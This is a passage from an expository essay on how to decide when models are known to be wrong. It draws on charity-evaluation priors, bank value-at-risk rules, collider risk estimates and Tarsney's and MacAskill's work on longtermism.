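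Counting rivals is also a problem. Dawid and colleagues treat theories that differ only in the value of a parameter as one theory. By that rule, power laws with exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 are the same theory, although they fall on opposite sides of the threshold that Karnofsky thought crucial.

### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen noted in 1989 that the best available explanation may be "the best of a bad lot". Choosing it makes sense only if the truth is probably among the explanations considered, and comparing them can't show that it is.

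Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that the history of science gives a positive reason for doubt, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors came to accept. One of his cases is Darwin's theory of heredity, in which every part of the body sends particles to the reproductive organs, which pass them on to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin didn't consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defended Stanford's argument against a critic who had called it a red herring.

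Unconceived alternatives also count against the claim that Karnofsky's conclusion would survive any improvement. He hadn't seen the models that later readers would propose, so he was guessing that they would support it. The calculations with rival priors showed that he was partly right. Those priors still support heavy discounts for unreliable estimates, but not always his conclusion that a larger claim can deserve less weight.

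### Rejecting a model without replacing it

Statisticians regularly find faults in models before they have better ones. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend fitting a model to the data, using it to simulate new data sets and checking whether the real data look like the simulated ones. If the real data fall far outside the simulated range, the model is wrong in at least that respect. The check doesn't require a rival model. They treat the prior as part of the model, so the check applies to it too. Shulman's vaccination example was an informal check of this kind.

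Bayes' rule can't supply a better model, because it only shifts probability among the possibilities that someone has written down. If all of these are false, the posterior tends to settle on the closest approximations among them, which may still be badly wrong about the quantity that matters. Adding a "none of the above" entry is difficult, because someone would have to calculate how probable the data are if every listed model is false. Even then, the extra entry would usually change the results substantially.

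Gelman and Shalizi give the example of Newtonian physics around 1900. Before physicists had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it, Mercury's orbit, the photoelectric effect and several other anomalies had already made it clear that the theory would have to change. But Kuhn was right that nobody stopped using Newton's laws in the meantime, and engineers still use them. People can keep calculating with a theory they no longer believe. It is therefore reasonable for Karnofsky to ask for an alternative model when donors are deciding what to use, but this doesn't answer the objection that the prior is false.

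Another of their examples shows how a better model can overturn a conclusion. Gelman and Gary King studied how redrawing electoral districts affects the bias of American state legislatures towards one party. The usual model assumes that redrawing shifts this bias by the same amount everywhere. They fitted it, plotted the results and saw that the assumption was false. Their next model led to a completely different conclusion, that redrawing mainly reduced bias, whichever party had been benefiting. Before making the plot, they could truthfully have said that they had no better model with different implications.

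Wendy Parker, a philosopher who writes about climate models, argues that researchers should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not whether it is good in general. A climate model might be adequate for projecting average global temperature but not rainfall in a single valley. By this standard, a donor can use the log-normal prior to compare two health charities without accepting what it implies about the far future. But success with health charities would be no evidence that the prior works for existential risk.

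### When several models agree

In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins proposed a way to gain confidence in a result when every available model is false. Researchers build several models of the same system, each with different simplifications. If all the models give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers now call this method robustness analysis.

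Agreement among models is strong evidence only if they don't share assumptions that could lead them to the same error. Suppose a conclusion is false and each of five models has a 30 percent chance of supporting it. If their errors are independent, all five will support it about 0.2 percent of the time. Now suppose the five share an assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being wrong in a way that produces the false conclusion by itself. All five will then support the conclusion at least 20 percent of the time, and adding more models with the same assumption won't reduce that figure. Parker raised a similar concern in 2011 about climate models, which often share simplifications and even computer code.

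Karnofsky argues that his answer to ever-larger claims is robust because it held up under several different priors. But each of those calculations assumed that the error grows in proportion to the claim, so trying more priors could not have shown how much his answer depended on that assumption.

Support from a different kind of argument is worth more. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested in 2011 that a charity is in the best position to explain its own estimate and has the most to gain from doing so. If it can't, donors have reason to suspect that no good explanation exists. This argument doesn't assume a bell curve or a rule about how errors grow. It supports Karnofsky's practice of asking charities critical questions, but not ranking a large, well-explained claim below a small one.

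### Value at risk

Banks have had to decide what to do with a faulty model while money depended on it. *Value at risk*, or VaR, is a loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If its one-day VaR at the 99 percent level is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. *In-depth introduction*, an article on Risk.net, explains that from 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, let banks base the capital for their trading on either internal VaR models or a standard formula.

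The finance professor Philippe Jorion was a leading supporter of value at risk (VaR). Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, wrote that VaR figures contain errors because banks estimate them from limited samples, but he still called VaR "an indispensable tool". In 1997 he and Nassim Taleb, then an options trader, argued about it in the magazine *Derivatives Strategy*. Taleb (1997), in *Against Value-at-Risk*, wrote that they agreed on many core points. Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted banks to suspend it.

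Taleb thought the models measured rare losses too badly to be worth having. Markets kept producing moves of 7 to 30 standard deviations, and he argued that anyone who checked how rare such moves should be under the models would reject them. He also expected managers to take larger risks because the number reassured them, and to use it as an alibi afterwards. He wanted to replace the models with lists of scenarios without probabilities, such as a loss of $150,000 if two securities fell to particular prices. He added that simple arithmetic, without a probability model, would have exposed some well-known disasters, since a 10 percent fall can bankrupt an investor at ten-to-one leverage.

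People don't necessarily have to use some model until a better one is available. A bank, for example, can limit its leverage or prepare for particular scenarios instead. But it can't prepare for every scenario, so someone still has to judge informally which ones are probable enough to matter.

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, blamed a 27 percent loss at one of the bank's hedge funds on "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare such a move would be if losses followed a normal curve and markets opened 250 days a year.

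| Size of loss, in standard deviations | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years |
| 5 | 13,900 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁰ years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Commentators at the time estimated that a 25-standard-deviation event would happen once in 100,000 years. On a normal curve, a loss that occurs this often is about 5.4 standard deviations.

Dowd and colleagues dismissed the objection that real losses have heavy tails as true but irrelevant, since moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. They underestimated how much the shape of the tail matters. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom looks roughly like a bell curve in the middle but has a power-law tail with an exponent of 3. Under that distribution, a loss of 25 standard deviations or more happens about once in 295 years. Two in a row would still happen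 only once in 22 million years if the days were independent, but bad days in markets tend to cluster. Goldman may also have estimated its standard deviation from an unusually calm period. The losses are therefore strong evidence against a normal curve with that standard deviation and independent days, but much weaker evidence against VaR calculations in general.

Taleb made a related point in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) about the 1998 collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which at least two of its partners had called a ten-standard-deviation event. He compared the partners' model to a ruler. Someone who measures a table with an unreliable ruler may learn more about the ruler than about the table. The probability of a loss at least that large is about 1 in 10²³ on a normal curve and about 1 in 4,800 on the heavy-tailed curve above. If those are the only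 two possibilities, someone who favoured the normal curve by a million to one before the loss should favour the heavy-tailed curve by 27 trillion to one after it.

That calculation does use a rival, but a very rough one would do. Many other heavy-tailed curves would also beat the normal curve by an enormous margin, so we can reject the normal curve without finding the right one. Similarly, Karnofsky demanded that his critics produce a specific prior. They needed one to calculate what a charity was worth, but not to show that a normal prior was wrong.

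### What replaced it

According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Revised market risk framework*, weaknesses in the rules had left banks with materially too little capital for their trading before the financial crisis. The law firm CMS reported in *BIS* (2012) that the remedies proposed in May 2012 included moving from value at risk (VaR) to *expected shortfall*. The Basel Committee, which the Bank hosts, defines expected shortfall as the average of all potential losses beyond the VaR.

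Suppose a trader gains $1 million on 99.5 percent of days and loses $1 billion on the rest. VaR at the 99 percent level shows no loss, because the $1 billion loss occurs on fewer than one day in a hundred. Expected shortfall at 97.5 percent, the level the committee eventually chose, averages the worst 2.5 percent of days and shows a loss of about $199 million.

But a bank still has to estimate those extreme losses, and a thin-tailed model will underestimate them under either measure. On a normal curve, VaR at 99 percent is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 97.5 percent is 2.34, so switching measures makes almost no difference. On the heavy-tailed curve, the figures are 2.62 and 2.91. Taleb warned in 1997 that fattening the tails after each crisis would be like building a Maginot line, because the next big loss wouldn't resemble the last.

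The regulators still proposed to keep VaR for back-testing, in which a bank compares its past forecasts with its actual results. VaR suits that purpose because anyone can count the days on which losses exceeded it. The reform also requires tests of whether a bank's internal models properly reflect the risks of each trading desk. A desk that fails has to use the standard formula, even if the bank has no better model of its own.

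Agreement on a better measure hasn't led to quick adoption. In June 2026, fourteen years after the first proposal, the European Commission put off the new rules until the end of 2029, unless governments or the European Parliament veto the delay. According to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, the Commission wanted to see how the United States and Britain would apply the same standards, to avoid putting European banks at a disadvantage. In October, Bautzer (2026) reported in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the temporary relief had done little to encourage European banks to use internal models.

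A bank can check its VaR model against about 250 results a year, but donors rarely find out how much good a charity did and may never find out whether it prevented a catastrophe. A faulty prior can therefore go unnoticed for much longer than a faulty VaR model. Underestimating the tail also affects donors differently, because it makes them pass over opportunities instead of taking excessive risks as a bank would.

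### When is it reasonable to keep using the model?

Whether to keep using a model with a known fault depends partly on whether the region where it fails affects the decision. A donor can test this by changing only that region and seeing whether the choice changes. Suppose that two health charities have estimates of 10 and 5, each typically wrong by a factor of 2. The first charity comes out about 1.9 times as good as the second under both a log-normal prior whose standard deviation is a factor of ten and a power-law prior with an exponent of 1.5. The two priors disagree enormously about extreme values, which doesn't matter for this comparison but does for existential risk, where Dickens's adjusted estimates for the same work differed by 28 orders of magnitude depending on the prior.

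A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision without a better model. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) sets a maximum probability for a misfortune across competing models. One of its examples fits a normal curve to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 2015 to 2022, with a standard deviation of about 1.19 percent. On that curve, a one-day loss of more than 15 percent has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻³⁷. Cantelli's inequality, which covers every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, gives a maximum of about 0.6 percent. An investor who would make the same choice at both figures doesn't need to know which distribution is right. The maximum still assumes that the standard deviation will stay the same.

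It also matters whether anyone knows the direction of the error. If a risk model is known to underestimate large losses, a bank can trust its warning that a position is too dangerous, but not its indication that a position is safe. Supervisors had allowed for errors in VaR since 1996 by making banks hold capital of at least three times their average VaR. The precaution was sensible, but knowing the direction of an error doesn't reveal its size, and banks still had too little capital.

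For a charity with an unusually high estimate, a prior with too thin a tail makes the adjusted value too low. If the charity still looks best after that adjustment, the donor can be more confident in it, since the error counted against it. If it doesn't, the donor has learned much less. This reasoning works only if no other fault makes the adjusted value too high, and a log-normal prior has such a fault because it leaves out the possibility that a project does harm. For work on a dangerous technology, nobody in the debate had shown which of these errors was larger, so a donor couldn't treat the adjusted value as either a minimum or a maximum.

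## How can a decision allow for the chance that the model is wrong?

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses scientific reports that make some disaster look almost impossible, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. It points out that a figure like one in a billion is the probability of the disaster assuming the report's argument is sound. Readers also need to know how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the disaster would be in that case.

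### Adding the chance of a flaw

Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. By the rules of probability,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the bar means "given". In the paper's example, the report's figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

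The same formula can correct a prior whose tail is too thin. Suppose a prior gives an event a probability of 10⁻²², the prior has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the event would then have a probability of one in 1,000. The total is

0.99 × 10⁻²² + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵

Replacing the prior's own figure with 10⁻¹² or 10⁻⁴⁰ would now leave the total practically unchanged. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made there would cause a disaster. The actual risk can't be that small unless the chance of a relevant mistake is also that small.

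Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments fail. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. Both figures are weak evidence about physics, but Ord and colleagues also give a more relevant example, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Physicists had calculated that its chance of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of error overall.

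Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for the collider's safety when it had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to notice if they had. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. The disaster was still extremely unlikely even though the argument was flawed, so one in a thousand may be far too high for P(X | not A) in some cases.

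A second argument reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one, because both would have to fail. Mangano gives three arguments against the danger from black holes: any black holes would evaporate; any that lasted would be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which seems unlikely; and dense stars would not have survived if such black holes could grow fast. Like agreement among models, multiple arguments help much less if they share a faulty assumption.

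### Ord and Karnofsky on model error

Ord mentioned the paper in the comments on GiveWell's blog in August 2011, as evidence that he already adjusted estimates for possible mistakes. Karnofsky replied that the paper used a method he had just argued against, and quoted a passage in which Ord and his co-authors apply their formula to their own work. They suppose their reasoning has a 90 percent chance of being wrong, in which case the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand. The 10 percent chance that they are right still raises the probability to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

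Karnofsky thought this had the same fault as the fixed discounts he had criticised in his post. Admitting a 90 or 99.99 percent chance of error sounds cautious but can leave an aggressive estimate almost intact. Ord answered that the paper was consistent with Bayesian probability and avoided normal and log-normal priors for reasons he thought too off-topic to explain. Karnofsky replied that his complaint didn't depend on the shape of the prior.

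The formula follows from the rules of probability, so Karnofsky's complaint can only be about the numbers that people put into it. Ord didn't want people to dismiss a disaster because one argument made it look impossible, so his correction raises a very small probability. Karnofsky's correction lowers a very large value, to keep people from acting on one argument that made a donation look extraordinarily good. Both corrections move a figure towards what a person would have believed without the argument. Ord and his co-authors noted that doubt about an argument should also lower an extremely high probability.

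One rule can do both jobs if it treats an extreme result as evidence that the calculation is flawed, as with the botched estimates described earlier. Suppose that nine in ten calculations are sound, one true value in a billion is near a million, and one flawed calculation in a thousand gives an answer near a million. A calculation that gives a million then has only about a nine-in-a-million chance of being sound, so the claim is worth about 9, whereas a flat 90 percent discount would have left it at 100,000.

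### Where cautious principles conflict

Tiny probabilities of enormous benefits are harder, because raising the probability also raises the value of acting on it. In his 2014 page on extreme model uncertainty, Karnofsky listed three principles that he often saw people apply to such cases:

- A single probability can express how strongly a person believes something, and the person can find it by imagining bets.
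- A person who is unsure should avoid extreme probabilities, and should rarely go below one in a million for a debatable claim.
- After making any adjustments, the person should take the action with the highest expected value.

Karnofsky agreed that imagining bets is often useful, but he thought the principles failed when combined. Someone who can't judge whether a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives might put the chance at one in a million, to avoid overconfidence. The donation would then save 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation, which would make them certain where to give even though they had started by admitting ignorance.

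The second principle also conflicts with the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1. If a person is unsure about two million such events and gives each a probability of at least one in a million, the total is at least 2. So the person has to give some of the events a lower probability while still being unsure about them. Karnofsky didn't want people to lower every uncertain probability either, and he said readers had wrongly thought he did.

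As in his 2013 replies to Kaas, he preferred to adjust the value of the whole action rather than the separate probabilities. He argued that general experience usually bears much more on whether an action is worthwhile than on whether a particular claim is true.

Some people objected that Ord and colleagues' method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that a dropped pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. The same reasoning applies to donations. If a donor's model is wrong, a vast benefit might have one chance in 1,000 of happening with the donation and the same chance without it. In that case, the possibility of error is no reason to donate. A collider is different because physicists can describe ways in which running it might cause a disaster, and leaving it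 off poses no comparable danger, so the possibility of error is a reason for caution.

### When every available model is wrong

Philosophers call "none of the above" the *catch-all hypothesis*. Using the formula requires estimating how probable an event is under this hypothesis, and Ord and his co-authors admitted that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea".

Allowing for a model's errors is hard partly because models can be wrong in very different ways. The paper distinguishes a mistaken theory, a model that applies a good theory badly, and a slip in the calculation. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test, predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactive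 heating, and his figure was more than a hundred times too low. Someone who knew in advance that both estimates were wrong still wouldn't have known that the first was off by a factor of about two or three and the second by more than a hundred.

If the catch-all makes no definite predictions, a person also can't tell how far evidence should raise its probability. Suppose a person gives the catch-all a 1 percent chance and then sees something their model gave a one in a million chance. The catch-all's probability rises to 99 percent if it gave that observation a one in 100 chance, but only to 9 percent if it gave it a one in 100,000 chance.

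The problem is worse for values than for probabilities. Since no probability can exceed 1, a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong can add at most one percentage point to the probability of a disaster. But there is no obvious limit on how much good an action might do if the model is wrong, so the same 1 percent chance could change the action's expected value by almost any amount.

### Mixing several priors

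For example, a donor could spend $10,000 on aid that saves ten lives. According to one calculation, an unfamiliar project would save a billion lives for the same money. The donor thinks the calculation has one chance in 10,000 of being right, and expects the project to achieve nothing if the calculation is wrong.

One response is to weight each model's result by the probability that the model is right. The project is then worth 100,000 lives, and the donor funds it. Beckstead described this as his first instinct in a comment on Karnofsky's GiveWell essay *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). The main advantage of weighting is that the weights can change with the evidence, so a model that keeps predicting badly loses influence.

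But a model with extreme implications can dominate an average across models even when its weight is small. Suppose a donor gives 99 percent of the weight to a log-normal prior with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and 1 percent to a power law with an exponent of 1.5. The chance of a value above 10¹⁰ is about 10⁻²³ under the log-normal alone and about 10⁻¹⁷ under the mixture, with nearly all of the latter coming from the power law. If the power law's exponent were 1 or less, the mixture's expected value would be infinite, however small the power law's weight. Adding models to the mixture also reduces the chance that all of them are wrong, but doesn't eliminate it.

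### Using a range of probabilities

The donor might not want to commit to one chance in 10,000. If the calculation's chance of being right could be anywhere between one in a trillion and one in 10,000, the project would save between 0.001 and 100,000 lives in expectation. Aid saves ten lives, so the donor can't use this range to choose between them.

Imagined bets can produce such a range. A person who would bet on an event at 99 to 1 must think its probability is at least 1 percent. If they would also bet against it at even odds, they must think its probability is at most 50 percent. Karnofsky observed that people tend to treat a narrow gap between the two limits as a sign of careful thought. He would rather take neither side of a bet at a million to one.

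Ord and colleagues applied limits of this kind to the Large Hadron Collider. As an illustrative standard, they required that running it cause no more than 1,000 expected deaths, counting only the 6.5 billion people then alive. The chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and they couldn't find plausible figures that met the standard.

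The verdict is less secure than it sounds because it depends on the estimated chance of a flaw. The paper's opening example assumes a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster given a flaw. Combined with a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, that gives 650 expected deaths, which meets the standard. With a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, it gives 6,500, which doesn't. The calculation still shows which numbers the decision depends on, and physicists could then work on those.

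When a range contains both answers, a donor needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. This rule can guard against both Ord's mistake and Karnofsky's, but the donor's choice under it depends on where the uncertainty lies. Suppose a disaster would kill ten billion people, and a donor can either remove the risk or save ten lives through aid. If the probability of the disaster could be anywhere from 10⁻²² to 10⁻⁵, the worst case is 100,000 expected deaths, so the donor removes the risk. If the probability is known to be 10⁻⁵ but the project to remove the risk might not work at all, the worst case is that the money achieves nothing, so the donor chooses aid. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people can't avoid using rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also one of the options.

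### Limiting the influence of any one model

Karnofsky's 2014 essay contrasts two ways of making a decision. *Sequence thinking* puts a best guess into each part of a single model and accepts the result. *Cluster thinking* looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits how much an uncertain perspective can count. Under cluster thinking, the donor above would treat the calculation as one weak point in the project's favour. If experts and past experience favoured aid, the donor would choose aid even if the calculation gave a billion billion lives.

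Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker cuts the vaccine estimate by 50 percent twice, and cuts the space estimate by 95 percent, then 75, then 80, then 95 again, for reasons that include expert opinion and the poorer record of such charities. These cuts leave a quarter of the vaccine estimate and 1/8,000 of the space estimate. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high as the vaccine charity's, which is the weakness he had seen in Ord's method.

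Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect better decisions from cluster thinking. A long chain of reasoning can fail because one step is wrong. Robin Hanson, for instance, had defended paying to have one's body frozen after death by listing ten conditions for it to work, each with a probability of 50 to 80 percent. If one of them really had a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson had missed a condition that unlikely, his estimate would be far too high. Forecasters also tend to combine several models, and they would suspect a programming error if one model's result differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion. Karnofsky's most persuasive example is a drunk person who has thought of an argument for jumping from a height. A fixed limit on strange arguments doesn't depend on the person's impaired judgement, as any discount they apply for being drunk would.

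Robert Wiblin, commenting on the essay, imagined a donor who learns that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone had thought. A charity promoting space colonisation already had the highest possible score for the size of its potential benefit, so the discovery doesn't change the donor's assessment. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often, but that its failures come when the most is at stake. Karnofsky replied that ignoring the discovery could be quite rational, and it is if the donor has little idea whether the charity makes colonisation more likely. But a larger number from astronomers isn't suspicious in the way a larger number from a mugger is, and putting a limit on the whole argument means discarding good evidence about one part of it.

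Beckstead objected that an uncertain but important consideration should sometimes determine the decision. He would want to take an action that was weird, rude and against company policy if he could imagine that not taking it would lead to a nuclear meltdown. Karnofsky answered that certainty sets only an upper limit on an argument's weight. A moderately certain argument can count for a lot if the stakes are high, but an extremely uncertain one can't. His answer doesn't settle what to do about a meltdown that someone can barely imagine. On his page about model uncertainty, Karnofsky also endorsed taking precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of, which would bring back some of Ord's caution as a separate perspective. The decision then depends on which rules of thumb a person includes and how much they trust each one.

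That freedom makes it easy to rationalise. Helen Toner, another commenter, asked how to distinguish someone who is weighing many perspectives from someone who produces a new argument whenever somebody refutes the last one. Karnofsky said this was often hard and that he made mistakes in both directions. He recommended using sequence thinking to explore an idea, partly because its assumptions are easier to criticise, and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

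### Combining models by formula

Karnofsky (2014), in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, showed how a formula could limit the influence of an uncertain model. Alice is considering investing $1,000 in a friend's company. She roughly calculates that the investment is worth $20,000, with a likely range from $20 to $20 million. The record of similar investors suggests $1,454, and the opinions of two friends suggest $500. Karnofsky combined the probability curves for these three estimates by taking their geometric mean, multiplying their heights at each value and taking the cube root. The combined curve had a median of $960.

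He then raised the estimate in Alice's calculation to $10⁵⁰ and made it far more uncertain, and the median fell slightly, to $896. When he instead made her original calculation more certain, with an 80 percent chance of at least $10,000, the median rose to $6,569. The means, which he gave later in the comments on his essay, followed a similar pattern, at about $5,300 in the first two cases and $11,700 in the third. This partly answers the complaint that he had relied on medians, at least for this example.

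The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt showed in the same comments that the result doesn't always hold. Suppose one model's curve falls as the inverse square of the value and another's is almost flat. Their geometric mean falls only as the inverse of the value, so its tail is much heavier than the first model's. The almost flat model can then raise the combined curve's expected value by any amount, depending on how far it extends. Adding a near copy of an existing model also changes the answer, although it adds hardly any information. Karnofsky accepted that in some cases the geometric mean wouldn't limit uncertain models as he wanted, and that a better method would track how independent the models are.

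Beckstead gave a simpler counterexample, in which one model's estimate of an action's value is 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and another's is 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. Weighting the estimates by the inverse of their variances gives 1,089, while giving each model an equal chance of being right gives 5,500. Karnofsky defended the lower figure because the first model is much more precise. Cotton-Barratt, like Yudkowsky in 2011, thought such a sharp conflict was a sign that one of the models was badly wrong.

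In its 2023 plan, GiveWell said it would use considerations outside the model to make up for mistakes in the model's structure, but that it had not yet decided which considerations to use or how much weight to give them.

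## What do simple priors say about humanity's distant future and our influence on it?

Several philosophers have used simple models of the very distant future to test *longtermism*, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions might affect that future. These models simplify at least as much as Karnofsky's prior did, and they omit possibilities that nobody can rule out. But most of them already have alternatives, so we can check whether switching models changes the conclusion.

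### How long a benefit would have to last

One objection to longtermism is that nobody can predict what an action will do thousands of years from now. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tests this objection by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on existential risks, such as engineered pandemics, would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years, and Tarsney counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years.

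He calls the increase in the chance of survival p, and deliberately sets it very low. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on improving the chance of survival for a thousand years, it would rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of that effort, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Even if the research succeeds, its effect may not last. Civilisation might survive the thousand years and then destroy itself, or it might die out and another intelligent species might take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the research worked. In Tarsney's model, such events happen at an average rate of r per year, so the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

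In his *steady-state model*, humanity never leaves the Solar System and produces the same value vₑ every year until a final date T:

value of the research = p × vₑ × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = p × vₑ × (1 − e^(−rT))/r

Tarsney sets T at 500 million years, roughly the earliest that the Sun might make the Earth uninhabitable. He sets vₑ at six billion years of healthy life per year, which is 600,000 times the value of the health programmes. Unless r is tiny, the research is then worth about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸/r times as much as the health programmes. The research is better only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or fewer than one event every 83 million years.

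In his *cubic growth model*, people also settle other stars, spreading in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they have reached, n(t), grows with the volume of a sphere, and each star adds a value of vₛ per year:

value of the research = p × ∫₀ᵀ (vₑ + vₛ × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

Tarsney assumes that an average star supports 300 million people. While the settlers are within the Milky Way, n(t) is about 9 × 10⁻⁸ × t³. Since the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, settling space adds about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶/r⁴. With this term included, the research is the better choice if r is below 0.000135 a year, which is one event every 7,400 years, or a 1.3 percent chance per century.

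The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

| Average time between events | Steady-state model | Cubic growth model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

An earlier draft, Tarsney (2020), compared the research with cash transfers worth 3,000 years of healthy life, and its threshold for the cubic model was 0.000182. The later version more than tripled this benchmark, but the threshold fell by only a quarter because the value depends on the fourth power of r.

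The steady-state threshold depends much more on p. Tarsney mentions Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies that p is at least 10⁻⁷ for $1 million. At that value, the research is the better choice in the steady-state model whenever r is below 0.06 a year, and Tarsney is reasonably confident that r is below 0.01. So the case for longtermism depends on space settlement in these models partly because he chose such a low p.

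Both models assume that r never changes. Tarsney chose this assumption because it is unfavourable to longtermism, since many people expect the danger to fall once humanity has learned to control its technology or has spread to other planets. They also assume that survival stays good. But a civilisation might swing between good and terrible conditions for millions of years, in which case the expected value of saving it could be close to zero. Tarsney doubts that the good and the bad would cancel so exactly, but he thinks the worry deserves investigation.

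### How much depends on settling space

When r lies between the two thresholds, the models lead to different conclusions about where the money should go. Tarsney gives each model some weight. He argues that a probability below one in 1,000 would be overconfident both for large-scale space settlement and, given settlement, for r being one in a million or less. Even if all the remaining probability goes to a dangerous future, the research is worth 47 times as much as the health programmes. Nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a million, and the two choices would be equally valuable if that probability were about one in 47 million.

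A safe future can dominate the average because the value rises so steeply as r falls. Suppose r is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in a million. If we put the average of the two rates into the cubic model, the research is worth about 0.005 times as much as the health programmes. If we instead calculate the value at each rate and then average the two values, it is worth 24 million times as much. The second method is correct for someone who doesn't know the rate, but it lets the less dangerous possibility almost entirely determine the answer.

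Tarsney also considers a future in which settlers surround stars with computers that run simulated minds. He uses Nick Bostrom's estimate that an average star could support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy people. If there is at least a one-in-a-million chance of this happening, given that people settle space, the research becomes worth about 160 billion times as much as the health programmes. Almost all of that value comes from a combination of assumptions with a probability of one in a trillion. One reviewer suggested that the chance of such computers might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make their contribution negligible. Tarsney thought this overconfident, but admitted that the evidence didn't clearly rule it out.

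Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the objection for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities. Others do mind, including the philosopher Bradley Monton, who has proposed ignoring probabilities below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. On Tarsney's figures, a $1 million grant has a 2 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving a civilisation that goes on to settle space safely, so Monton would ignore that chance. With Todd's estimate of p, the chance is at least 10⁻¹³, so Monton would count it. So the disagreement is as much about what a grant can achieve in the next thousand years as about what happens afterwards.

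### Whether this is the most influential time

Someone who accepts longtermism still has to decide when to spend their money. William MacAskill argued that waiting has a large advantage. An investment that earns 5 percent a year above inflation grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, while a civilisation that may last for billions of years loses little from the delay. Spending now makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good.

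The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) defines a time's influence as the expected good a person can do by spending a given amount directly at that time. He describes two reasons for thinking that the present is exceptional. Humanity may be passing through a short period of high extinction risk, or it may soon invent a technology, most likely advanced AI, that lets whoever controls it lock in their values permanently. Influence under this definition depends on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of history but had no way of knowing it was not influential. Later generations may be more influential than we are simply because they understand more.

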